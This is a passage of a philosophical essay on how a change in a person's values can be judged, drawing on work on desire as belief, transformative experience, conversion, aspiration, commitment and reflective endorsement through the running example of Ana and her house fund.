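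That removes Lewis's objection but doesn't make the thesis true. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a draft of the same paper, two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and the same goes for Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but no credence can be twice a number close to 1. The simple thesis fails because it allows for only good and not good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that desire should match expected goodness:

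V(A) = Σᵢ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Gᵢ means that the world is good to degree i. Saving both friends makes higher degrees of goodness more likely, so it can be twice as desirable as saving one. Broome thinks followers and opponents of Hume should both accept this.

Learning A changes V(A), but conditioning on A can't change a probability that was already conditional on A. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore conclude that what counts as "good to degree i" must shift with the person's attitudes. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had already suggested that the simple thesis could escape Lewis's objection in a similar way, if "good" means something like "I approve of it". They admit that this raises a problem. If Ana's "good" expressed one standard in January and another in June, her two judgements don't contradict each other, and it is hard to say what she changed her mind about. They reply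 that people assume their minds work alike, so a difference in attitudes suggests that somebody formed theirs badly. The shift that Bradley and Stefánsson need is less troubling, because it can come entirely from a change in the zero point, without changing the ranking of outcomes.

So Lewis didn't show that values can't be beliefs about what is good. But a repaired thesis wouldn't show that they are, because, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, someone who thinks value depends on desire can accept the same formula by reading "A is good" as "A will satisfy my considered desires".

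### Changing a value in order to serve it

A person's earlier values can also supply the standard. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that it is rational to change even a basic preference when having the new one would best satisfy the old one. In his example, you have no marbles and want as many of mine as you can get. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. If you refuse, you get none. Your desire for many marbles therefore gives you a reason to replace that desire. Macintosh says the change is rational even if I will give you five only once you have come to hate marbles, so that you end up with five you don't want.

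One objection is that changing your values would set you up for frustration. Macintosh answers that a rational choice serves the preferences a person has when choosing. Another objection is that you can't satisfy a preference by getting rid of it. But people buy life insurance so that their families will be comfortable after they die, which shows that a preference can be satisfied after the person has stopped having it. A third objection is that someone with new values would be a new person. Macintosh replies that persons are things that change in response to reasons. He compares a change of values that serves the old ones to a change of belief based on new evidence, and contrasts it with chemical brainwashing, which might produce a different person.

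The comparison with evidence is doubtful. In Marshall's interview *Thinking how to live*, Gibbard considers someone who doubts natural selection because doubting it will help his career. That gives him a reason to want to doubt the theory, but no reason to think it false. My offer of marbles looks similar, because it makes wanting five useful to you but gives you no evidence about whether five is a good number to want. Macintosh's standard also covers few of the changes that people argue about. Caring for her child won't get Ana a house, so her January values gave her no reason to make the change unless it served some deeper aim she already had.

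### Examining the reasons people give

When someone explains a change of values, other people can examine the explanation. Suppose Ana says she wanted the house mainly to impress her sister, and that impressing people isn't worth ten years of saving. Her old messages might show whether the first claim is true. The second is a value judgement, but a friend can still ask whether she applies it elsewhere, for instance to the expensive car she bought for the same reason, and whether she has thought about what renting with a child would be like. Cognitivists can use these questions to look for a false belief, and expressivists can use them to see whether her attitude would survive if she had more information and her attitudes were more coherent. Rafael, who came to value football while thinking it a waste of time, could offer much less to examine.

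Good answers to these questions still wouldn't show that Ana is right. A friend who says that Ana has finally seen what matters is judging how a house compares with time spent with a child, and someone with the opposite view would call the same change a lapse. In history C, the group would also say that she has finally seen what matters.

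## Transformative experience, conversion and aspiration

Ana has held both sets of values, but never at the same time, so she may be no better a judge of her own change than her friend or the group. In January she had no child and could only guess what having one would be like. In June she remembers wanting the house, but she looks back on that wish as a mother. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without it and changes her core preferences. Parenthood is their usual example.

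Such experiences cause trouble for the test of information, in which we judge what Ana wants now by what she would have wanted in January on the supposition that she had a child. If she had no real grasp of what she was supposing, her January answer is a poor standard.

### Paul on deciding whether to have a child

People deciding whether to have a child usually try to picture life with one and life without, and choose whichever looks better. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that this way of choosing is not rational, whatever they decide.

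Paul starts from the usual rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, for which rough estimates are good enough. If someone decides whether to have a child by picturing parenthood, the value of the outcome depends largely on what being a parent will be like for her. Paul holds that she cannot know this until she is a parent. She therefore can't assign the outcome even a rough value, so she can't use the rule to decide.

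To support the claim about knowledge, Paul borrows a thought experiment from Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physics and neuroscience of colour, but when she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have told beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position, because nothing earlier in life resembles seeing and touching one's own newborn, or the exhaustion and intensity of caring for it.

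Suppose Ana values a childless future at 10. Everything about parenthood that she can assess now, such as the cost and her parents' delight at a grandchild, is worth 4 to her in total. If x is the value of what being a parent will be like for her, having a child is worth 4 + x, which is better than remaining childless only if x is more than 6. If she faced only ordinary uncertainty about x, she could use an average of its possible values. Paul objects that Ana has no acceptable grounds for thinking that x is nearer to 20 than to −20, even if she happens to guess its value correctly.

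Special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. Under one such rule, maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can use it to order steak instead of an unfamiliar seafood dish, because he has eaten good and bad meals before and can rank them. But someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, or anything like it can't use the rule to decide whether to try it, because he can't rank the possible experiences of tasting it.

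A second difficulty is that having a child may change the preferences by which Ana would judge the result. She might rate a life of broken nights and school runs at 5 beforehand and at 15 once she is living it. Even if she could preview that life perfectly, she would still have to decide which rating should count.

### What other people's experience can show

Elizabeth Harman replies that people often have relevant evidence before they become parents. Her examples are someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling and someone who has watched a close friend become a parent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Paul answers that looking after other people's children teaches a person how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise her own. If Harman's experience was close enough to parenthood, Paul says, then becoming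 a parent was not transformative for her.

That answer saves the argument by narrowing it. We can no longer infer from the birth of Ana's child that she couldn't have foreseen what motherhood would be like. If she had helped raise a younger brother, she may have foreseen a good deal.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, make a more radical reply. They accept that nobody can fully know in advance what a radically new experience is like, but argue that people can still estimate how good it will be. In their main example, Mary reads about a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience that is new to almost all of them. Thousands have gone in, all of them report that they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent reason to go in. Likewise, people who have never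 suffered torture know that it would be terrible.

Parents' reports are far less uniform than that. If half the people who try durian fruit quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can put her chance of liking it at 50%. More realistically, she has a guidebook that says many people consider it a delicacy, a pen friend who calls it the king of fruits, and some prison guards who don't see the appeal. Dougherty and colleagues agree that it is hard to derive a probability from this evidence, but they think the difficulty has nothing to do with the experience being new. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

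Paul has a further objection to relying on other people's reports. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because, according to the statistics, she will be better off without. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally is setting aside her own view of her future. Bykvist (2015), in a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, thinks Sally is behaving sensibly, because she wanted a child in the expectation of being happy and has learned that she probably wouldn't be. Bykvist seems right, though it would be different if Sally had no wish of her own and simply did what a social scientist told her.

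Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024) reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Villiger still defends Paul's claim that the unknown part of an outcome's value can always outweigh the known part. But this establishes only a possibility, and Ana still makes plans for the summer even though an unlikely disaster could outweigh everything else in them.

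These replies seem to weaken the argument from ignorance, but they don't address the change in preferences. Dougherty and colleagues grant that this change raises a real problem, though an old one, and Bykvist thinks it was the real problem all along. Suppose Ana had asked twenty parents in January whether they still cared about owning a house, and sixteen had said no. She would have had a decent forecast of what she would come to want, but no reason yet to want it. Hearing that all twenty were happy with their new priorities wouldn't have helped much either, because they were judging by preferences that parenthood had given them. In one of Paul's examples, a vegetarian neighbour is bitten by a vampire against her will and now says that she loves being a vampire. She may be sincere, but it is hard to see her report as a recommendation to anyone who hasn't been bitten.

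### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already focused on this problem in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. In the smallest decisions, there is nothing to deliberate about. A shopper facing a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes has no reason to prefer one, and just picks (Oxford University Press, 2021). Big decisions change the people who make them, so that they no longer have the beliefs and desires on which they based the choice.

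Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person approves of having them. On whether he chose rightly, she asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

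She calls a decision like his opting. The person knows that the step will change what he cares about and that he can't take it back, and afterwards he still thinks of the life he turned down as one he might have had. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) mentions Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. In *Opting*, an essay of the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit already contrasted this with converting and drifting. When someone converts, the new outlook takes hold and the old one stops being a possibility, so he doesn't weigh two lives that both seem open to him. Someone who drifts takes a series of small steps that don't look momentous, and realizes only later that they have led to a different life. Long relationships often grow like this. No single coffee or dinner transforms either person, but after thirty years each may have become someone neither could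 have imagined at the start.

Ullmann-Margalit doubts that opting can be rational in the sense of picking the best option, but she thinks it can be reasonable. She advises making the break smaller and keeping a way back. A couple considering marriage, for example, might live together first. This is sound advice where it applies, but it doesn't apply to having a child, which can't be done partially. Each small step may also slightly change the preferences that a person brings to the next, so someone who follows the advice carelessly could end up drifting. To avoid that, they would have to stop now and then, while they still remember what they wanted at the start, and ask whether they would have wanted to arrive here.

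Chang (2015) objects in *Transformative Choices* that decision theory can handle big decisions. Before becoming a parent, Old Person can find out how parenthood changes people, let that knowledge affect what he wants now, and then act on his present preferences. Learning that he would become happy but boring might make the risk more attractive to him or horrify him, but he can follow the rule either way. The rule seems fine for making a choice, but it doesn't help us judge a change that has already happened. The present preferences are Old Person's before the change and New Person's after it, so each passes when judged by his own preferences.

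### Conversion

The Acts of the Apostles tells how Saul of Tarsus was travelling to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus when he saw a light from heaven and heard Jesus ask why Saul was persecuting him. He was blind for three days. When his sight returned, he began to preach the faith he had been trying to destroy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as more than a change of belief, because it altered how Saul lived and who he was.

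Much of Saul's conversion could have been belief revision. He was devoted to God both before and after Damascus, and he persecuted the Christians because he thought they were dishonouring God. If someone had asked him a week earlier what he ought to do if Jesus really was God's son, he might have answered that he ought to serve Jesus. His new aim would then derive from his old one together with a new belief. Whether that belief was justified is a separate question. A doctor who attributes the light he saw to a seizure will say that Saul had no evidence, while a Christian will say that he had the best evidence anyone could have.

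Other conversions are harder to fit into this pattern. Ullmann-Margalit notes that the word covers much more than religion, and cites conversions to and from communism. She also quotes the psychologist William James, who counted the sudden arrival of love, ambition, revenge or patriotic devotion as conversion. A gentle man who comes to live for revenge may have had no earlier aim that revenge serves.

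Could someone like this have had a reason to change before he was able to see it? Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), says that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the motivation to do it by sound deliberation from motivations he already has. This deliberation can include vividly imagining an outcome, and it can create new desires and destroy old ones, but it has to start from something the person cares about. In Williams's example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if Owen couldn't become motivated to join by deliberating soundly from what he cares about, his family are wrong to say he has a reason to.

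John McDowell replies in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995). He agrees that if Owen had the reason, it would have to be possible for Owen to come to see it and act on it, but he denies that Owen would have to get there by reasoning. People learn to see many considerations through their upbringing, not by arguing from what they already want. An adult whose upbringing left him blind to some of them might need something like a conversion. On McDowell's view, a conversion can bring someone to see matters correctly when no argument could, and the reason was there all along.

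This is somewhat plausible. A man who has never noticed other people's embarrassment may start noticing it after a humiliation of his own, and it would be odd to say that their embarrassment gave him no reason to be tactful before then. But McDowell's account depends entirely on where the person ends up, and the group in history C would say that Ana has ended up in the right place. McDowell could answer that the group is wrong about what matters, but an onlooker who is unsure what matters can't use that answer. Williams's test depends instead on the person's existing motivations, which an onlooker can at least investigate, but it implies that someone who is callous enough has no reason to be otherwise.

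Williams also pointed out that a perfectly sensible person's reasons may not be ours. Someone who can't stop at one drink has a reason to stay out of a bar that a person with perfect self-control doesn't have. So even if we knew how Ana would see things if she saw them correctly, we would still need to ask what she has reason to do, given her actual limits.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) compares a scientist's move from one broad theory to another to a conversion that nobody can force, and to the sudden switch when a drawing of a duck starts to look like a rabbit. Supporters of the two theories differ over which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so each side tends to argue from premises that the other rejects. Critics took Kuhn to mean that scientists change theories for no good reason. He later replied that scientists share several standards,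 including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that two reasonable people can apply or weigh these differently.

Kuhn's book has a good example of how a convert can respond to reasons. In the early nineteenth century, most leading French physicists thought that light was made of particles. Siméon Poisson, who opposed Augustin Fresnel's rival theory that light is a wave, worked out that it implied something absurd, a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. When an experiment showed the spot, the opposition largely collapsed. The physicists' old standpoint could not have led them to the wave theory by itself, but it let them see that the spot counted in the theory's favour before they accepted it.

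This suggests that a convert has a better claim to be responding to reasons if she can point to something she would have recognised as relevant before, such as a cruelty that her old outlook required her to overlook. The change should also depend on that thing, so her confidence should at least waver if she learned that the cruelty had never happened. It is not enough for the new outlook to explain why she used to disagree with it, because almost any outlook can do that. The group can tell Ana that she wanted a house only because she was afraid of being alone, and the explanation may feel like an insight even if it is false.

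Some real insights will fail this check, because a person's old outlook may have been too limited for her to recognise anything relevant. McDowell would say this, and we can't rule it out. But an outside observer can't tell such a conversion from one made without reasons.

### Choosing a value before understanding it

Most converts changed because something happened to them. Other people set out to change, which raises the question of what reason they can have for doing so if they don't yet understand what they are changing into.

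Paul proposes that a person can choose a transformative experience in order to discover what it is like and who she will become, so she doesn't need to know whether it will be good. Villiger reports an objection. If the value of discovering parenthood lies in how the discovery will feel, it is as unknowable beforehand as the rest of the experience. If it lies in something else, such as a wider range of experience, then by Paul's own argument the unknown feel of parenthood might outweigh it. Wanting to discover also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a monastery, because both would be discoveries. Chang finds it odd to think of having a child as a way of acquiring knowledge, since this leaves out the child.

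Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a better account of such people. Her aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she only partly grasps. Someone who takes a course to learn to appreciate wine may at first be unable to taste the subtleties that experts enjoy. She can't yet be acting for the sake of those subtleties, since she doesn't know what they are, and the pleasure she gets now hardly justifies the cost. Callard says that she acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that anticipates a value she hopes to understand later.

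A proleptic reason has one side that the aspirant can already appreciate and another that she can't yet. A student in a music course may need the prospect of a good grade to get her through a symphony. If she cared only about the grade, she would be satisfied once she had it. But if she aspires to love music, she sees her need for the grade as a sign that she doesn't love it yet, and she hopes to outgrow that need. She also differs from someone who studies wine to impress clients, because he already fully understands what he is after.

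Callard therefore counts a change of values as reasoned when the person was working to learn the new value. Unlike the person in Macintosh's marbles example, the aspirant doesn't have to justify the new value by the old ones. She admits from the start that her present view is incomplete, so she already gives her later view some authority. When she finally enjoys the symphony, her earlier self has no grounds for complaint, because she was trying to bring this about.

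Callard thinks that parenthood is often like this too. Many people think about having children for years, talk to parents, spend time with their friends' babies, and try to become more patient. Their decision to go ahead is, in Callard's words, "embedded in a longer transformative journey", whereas Paul's account makes it sound like a leap from ignorance to knowledge. How much of the change usually comes before the birth is partly a factual question, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists whether such transformations are sudden or gradual as a question for further research.

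The criterion is a better test of whether a change is the person's own than of whether it is an improvement. People can work hard to acquire a bad value. Suppose that Ana had sought out the group herself because she admired its members' calm, and had struggled for months to see possessions as they did. She would have fit Callard's description of an aspirant in every respect. Her change would then be much more her own than the one in history C, but that would not make the group's view of houses any truer. An aspirant can also lose her way halfway through, as when someone trying to learn to love music finds that she has come to love the company instead.

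### Commitment when reasons run out

Chang thinks that committing oneself to a choice can itself change a person. In the cases discussed so far, the change comes from something that follows the choice, such as the birth of a child or a year of listening to symphonies. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone. On Chang's view, the surgeon may become a different sort of person in making that choice, before she leaves for the war zone.

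The idea depends on a relation Chang calls being on a par. Two options are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose you can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equal, an extra £500 a year from the law firm would settle the matter. It usually doesn't, which suggests that they weren't equal. In such a case, the reasons the world supplies don't settle the choice. Chang holds that you can then commit yourself to music, and that your commitment gives you a new reason to pursue it, which makes it the right choice for you.

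Chang ranks reasons that the world supplies above those that people create by committing to something. A commitment can decide the matter only when the reasons the world supplies don't. This answers the worry that people could give themselves a reason to do anything by committing to it. A father, for example, can't make it right to buy his daughter a harmful toy by committing himself to her every whim.

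A different objection is harder for Chang to meet. If law and music really are on a par, you could have committed yourself to law just as rationally, and you would then have had a reason to prefer law. Your commitment may explain why music is now right for you, but it can't show that you have come to see anything you had missed. It is also unclear why a reason you created by an act of will should bind you once your will has changed. In January, Ana committed herself firmly to the house. If her commitment gave her a reason, did the reason disappear when her commitment ended, or did she act against it in June? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Chang's view is open to all the usual doubts about whether willing can create reasons.

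Still, Chang argues that a change in someone's circumstances can change their ordinary reasons. Her example is Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his sight. Afterwards he had less reason to read Braille and new reasons to visit museums, because he could see, whatever seeing felt like to him. In the same way, anyone who has a child has reasons to nurture and care for it, even if the child was an accident.

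### A child Ana planned, and one she didn't

History B leaves open how Ana came to have a child. Suppose first that she had wanted one for years. She had looked after her nephews at weekends, asked her friends what they had given up, and tried to become less attached to her own plans. Callard's account then vindicates much of the change, because Ana was working to learn what it is to put a child first and has now learned it.

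It doesn't follow that she was working to care less about the house. She might have pictured the child in its garden. Someone who aspires to one value often comes to care less about another without meaning to, and her effort to acquire the first doesn't count as effort to let go of the second. To count the whole of Ana's change as aspiration, we would need some sign that she expected her priorities to shift and was willing to let them. One such sign would be a message from the previous autumn saying that a baby would probably mean giving up the house, and that she could live with that.

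Suppose that the pregnancy was a surprise. Ana had no plans for motherhood in January and did nothing to prepare for it, yet within a week of the birth she would have given up the house without hesitation. Nothing about this change meets Callard's criterion, but that should not count against Ana, because the criterion describes one good way of coming to value something and there may be others. Most people did not work to acquire their love for their parents or their sense of humour, and nobody thinks the worse of them for having either.

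Chang's point about accidental children does apply to this Ana. She has new reasons to look after her child, and a mother who felt no pull from them would be missing something. It is less clear how those reasons bear on the house, since children need somewhere to live. If Ana explains that she would rather rent near her sister, who helps with the baby, than buy somewhere an hour away, her new priorities rest on something she could have understood in January. If all she can say is that the house has stopped mattering to her, she may still have come to see something, but no one, including her, can yet say what it is.

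## Endorsement on reflection

A person who can't explain a change in her values may still be able to say whether she stands by it. If the house has simply stopped mattering to Ana, someone can ask her to step back and consider whether she is content with that. Approving of one's own desire or value after stepping back in this way is called reflective endorsement, and several philosophers think a desire gets its authority from this endorsement.

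Whether Ana endorses her wish to spend the fund may depend on when and how someone asks her. On the evening she is angry, she may approve of spending it, but by breakfast she may no longer approve. She might also answer differently if she knew more, or if the question were about her reason for wanting the money rather than the wish itself. Theories of endorsement differ on these points, so Ana can meet the conditions of one and not those of another.

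### Who reflects, and on what

People want things, and they also want to have certain wants or be rid of them. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on this fact in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want to act on it. Usually people also want to act on the desire they want to have, as when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls wanting a desire to move you to act a second-order volition, and he thinks that only beings with such volitions are persons.

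Frankfurt compares two addicts who crave the same drug and always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. By siding with his desire to abstain, he makes that desire more truly his own, so he can sensibly say the craving moves him against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Ana on her angry evening may be like the first addict, wanting to spend the money and wishing she didn't. But Frankfurt doesn't require her to have thought hard about it, because he says people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

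In *The Sources of Normativity*, from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Christine Korsgaard describes someone who notices a strong desire and steps back from it. The desire no longer dominates her, but she now needs a reason to act and has to decide whether the desire is one. It is a reason if it withstands her scrutiny, and Korsgaard thinks this is what the word "reason" means.

The person scrutinises a maxim, which combines an action with its purpose. Korsgaard takes three maxims from Plato: "I will keep my weapon because I want it", "I will refuse to return your weapon because I want it", and "I will refuse to return your weapon because you have gone mad". Only the second is bad, although it shares its purpose with the first and its action with the third, so the fault must lie in how action and purpose fit together. Examining maxims suits Ana's case well, because her June message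 mentions only an action. She might readily endorse "I will empty the fund because the company may fail" but be ashamed of "I will empty the fund because otherwise the group will stop speaking to me".

Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by exposing it to the facts and seeing whether it survives, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Hubin (1991) explains in *Irrational Desires* that the person repeatedly pictures the available relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if she would lose it by doing this. Hubin's example is the desire to have children, which might not survive enough thought about dirty nappies and sleepless nights, though he supposes there are also considerations in its favour. To apply the test, Ana would have to picture ten years of saving and ten years of renting with a child, many times over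 and preferably when she is not tired.

In Peter Railton's account, the one who reflects is an imaginary adviser, A+. A+ is a person, A, given complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, however unappealing Lonnie finds them. Railton thinks the facts about Lonnie's body and situation, rather than Lonnie-Plus's approval, make the liquids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain the approval.

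Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also uses an adviser. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith explains that the adviser's desires had to be immune to reasoned criticism. The adviser makes no factual mistakes, imagines outcomes vividly, and has fairly general desires that form a unified whole. Two people could meet these conditions and still want different things, which Smith thought would make their desires arbitrary. He therefore added that everyone who met the conditions would have to converge on the same desires. He now thinks this answer was wrong and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent.

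| | Who reflects | What Ana would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Ana as she is | Do you want to be moved by your wish to spend the fund? |
| Korsgaard | Ana as she is | Is your reason for emptying the fund one that you could adopt as a principle? |
| Brandt | Ana after picturing the facts many times | Would you still want the money? |
| Railton | A fully informed Ana | What would she want you to want, given your actual situation? |
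| Smith, in 1994 | A fully informed and coherent Ana | Would everyone else's adviser agree with yours? |

Ana can answer Frankfurt's and Korsgaard's questions herself. The other questions require a guess about what she would want in conditions no human has ever been in. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to idealize a person, including full information, vivid imagination and a long process of argument between people with different perspectives. These might not all lead Ana to the same conclusion. Smith's last requirement also looks too strict here. He introduced it to make morality objective, and it would be surprising if all well-informed people had to agree about how much a house matters.

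### Where reflection stops

Suppose Ana wants to spend the money and also wants not to act on that desire. Watson objects to Frankfurt that the second desire is only one more desire, which leaves unexplained why it should count as what Ana really wants. She might not care whether it prevails, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire in its favour would raise the same question, and so would a fourth-order one.

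Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each desire would need endorsement by a higher one. He said that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it seems to amount to refusing to consider any higher desires.

Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes Frankfurt's later replies, one of which compares reflection to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the total, and then check the check, but it is reasonable to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting when she has no remaining conflict or doubt. Frankfurt calls her commitment at that point "wholehearted".

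The comparison with repeating a sum helps less than it seems to. Repeating a sum is useful because the sum has a right answer and a mistake would probably make the totals differ. But a faulty calculator can give the same wrong total every time. Frankfurt could reply that he only wants to know where Ana stands, and that when all her attitudes agree, there is nothing else for her to be wrong about. That seems a fair defence of endorsement as a test of whether a desire is hers, but it doesn't support the idea that endorsed changes are improvements.

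In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt tried another way of ending the regress. A person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, and satisfaction is just "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" the state of her mind as a whole. Since this absence isn't a desire, no one has to ask whether she endorses it. But a person can lack that inclination for poor reasons. After two months of broken sleep, Ana may be satisfied with her priorities only because she is too tired to imagine others.

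Wholeheartedness can also hide a conflict. The philosopher David Velleman discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved his father but also hated him and repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the repression made him ill, and that Frankfurt recommends much the same thing when he has people side with one desire and treat its rival as external to them. Frankfurt replied that repression pushes a desire out of consciousness, whereas someone can reject a desire while staying fully aware of it. His reply works for people who know what they are rejecting. It is less reassuring if Ana insists too often that the old Ana who wanted a house was never really her, because she might be repressing that desire.

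Watson's own proposal starts from judgments about actions instead of a hierarchy of desires. He thinks people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and then want to act on the corresponding desire because of their answer. On this view, a person's values are the aims and principles she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. Like Blackburn's sailors, she can question any one of them only by relying on others.

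This explains the angry evening well. Watson notices that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last. Ana may sincerely say tonight that saving is pointless. She would then be endorsing her wish to spend even though it doesn't reflect her values. Upbringing can also make a person's desires differ from his values. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it long after he has stopped seeing anything wrong with it.

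Korsgaard ends the regress with a "practical identity," a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Someone may be a friend, a Catholic and a psychiatrist, and each identity gives her reasons. Being a psychiatrist is reason enough for her not to repeat what her patients tell her.

In history B, though, Ana's practical identity also changed. In January she may have valued herself as someone who makes her own way, and in June she values herself as a mother. She would endorse different plans for the money under each identity. Korsgaard accepts that her argument so far doesn't settle how a person should conceive of herself. She then argues that everyone has obligations to humanity as such. Those obligations might rule out Ana cheating her landlord, but they seem unlikely to settle whether she should rent.

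In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel asks the more basic question of why a person who reflects has to decide anything. People notice many things about themselves that aren't up to them, such as being mortal, though they may have to decide how to feel about them. Ana's loss of interest in the house may be partly like this. She can decide what to do with the fund, but she may not be able to decide whether the house still excites her, just as she can't decide whether she likes celeriac.

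### Desires that fade for the wrong reason

Brandt's procedure depends only on which of Ana's desires are left at the end, not on her ability to take sides among them. Hubin thinks this is its flaw. Suppose you want to spend your life with someone, but your desire wouldn't survive learning every thought that person has ever had. You will never learn all those thoughts, so it is hard to see why this should count against the relationship. Similarly, a diner who would lose his appetite for tripe if he kept picturing where it comes from can still have a good reason to order it. Facts can destroy a desire because the person is insecure or squeamish, without showing that anything was wrong with the desire.

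Hubin thinks we should ask whether a desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. If a friend wants certain shares only to make money, and they are about to crash, she should stop wanting them. This only repeats the test of information. Hubin doubts that the facts can discredit a fundamental desire at all.

Adrian Piper makes a related objection in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. She argues that Brandt confuses reasoning with conditioning, the process by which people learn and unlearn associations. If she is right, his procedure distinguishes healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

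A defender of Brandt could count only the cases in which a person gives up a desire because the facts show her something wrong with it. This would deal with the tripe case. But the outcome would then depend on her judgement of what is wrong with a desire, and Brandt wanted a procedure that didn't rely on value judgements.

Even so, the procedure can be useful if we treat its results as evidence. If Ana's wish for a house disappeared as soon as she pictured the commute, it would be worth finding out whether she had thought about it before. Her reaction might point to something that settles whether she should still want the house, though it wouldn't settle the question by itself.

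### Advisers who have become strangers

An ideal adviser is harder to dismiss as merely squeamish, because the adviser considers what would be good for the real person. The theory needs an adviser because what a perfect Ana would want for herself could be useless to the real Ana. Railton points out that A+, the fully informed version of a person A, wants no more information for himself, since he already has all of it, but may well want A to seek some.

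Some critics think that basing a person's reasons on the advice of someone much wiser breaks the connection between those reasons and what can motivate her, since the advice may not move her. Tubert replies in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that the adviser's recommendations depend so heavily on the actual person's psychology that any reasons they produce must be connected with her motivation.

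Connie Rosati has pressed the worry furthest. Norlin's (1995) review of her article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes two objections, the first of which is that the adviser may care about things that the person doesn't. Suppose a tactless woman lists people's faults to them. Her adviser has to be able to feel for these people to understand fully how much this hurts them. If the woman has no such sympathy, it is unclear why she should care what her adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of himself who loves it would order the chocolate pie.

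Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could understand all the lives a person might lead. Trying liquorice or peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes. But only someone with the character required for a life of close attention to other people can fully appreciate that life, and the same is true of a life of resolute indifference to them. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that they would have no settled point of view from which to prefer either. If Rosati is right, there may be no fully informed Ana who can compare life as a mother with life without a child.

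Norlin doesn't think Rosati has proved this. He thinks she has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also suggests an amendment that she might accept, which is to give the adviser only as much information as the person is capable of having. A thesis on the subject, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's complaints, that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so ignores what they would like to become. The thesis replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so her adviser can take them into account.

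The amendment makes the theory more modest and easier to use. No one can consult an Ana who knows everything, but a friend can ask whether Ana has looked up the rents in her sister's town. The theory also loses much of what made the ideal adviser impressive, because an Ana who knows a little more than she does today may still be wrong.

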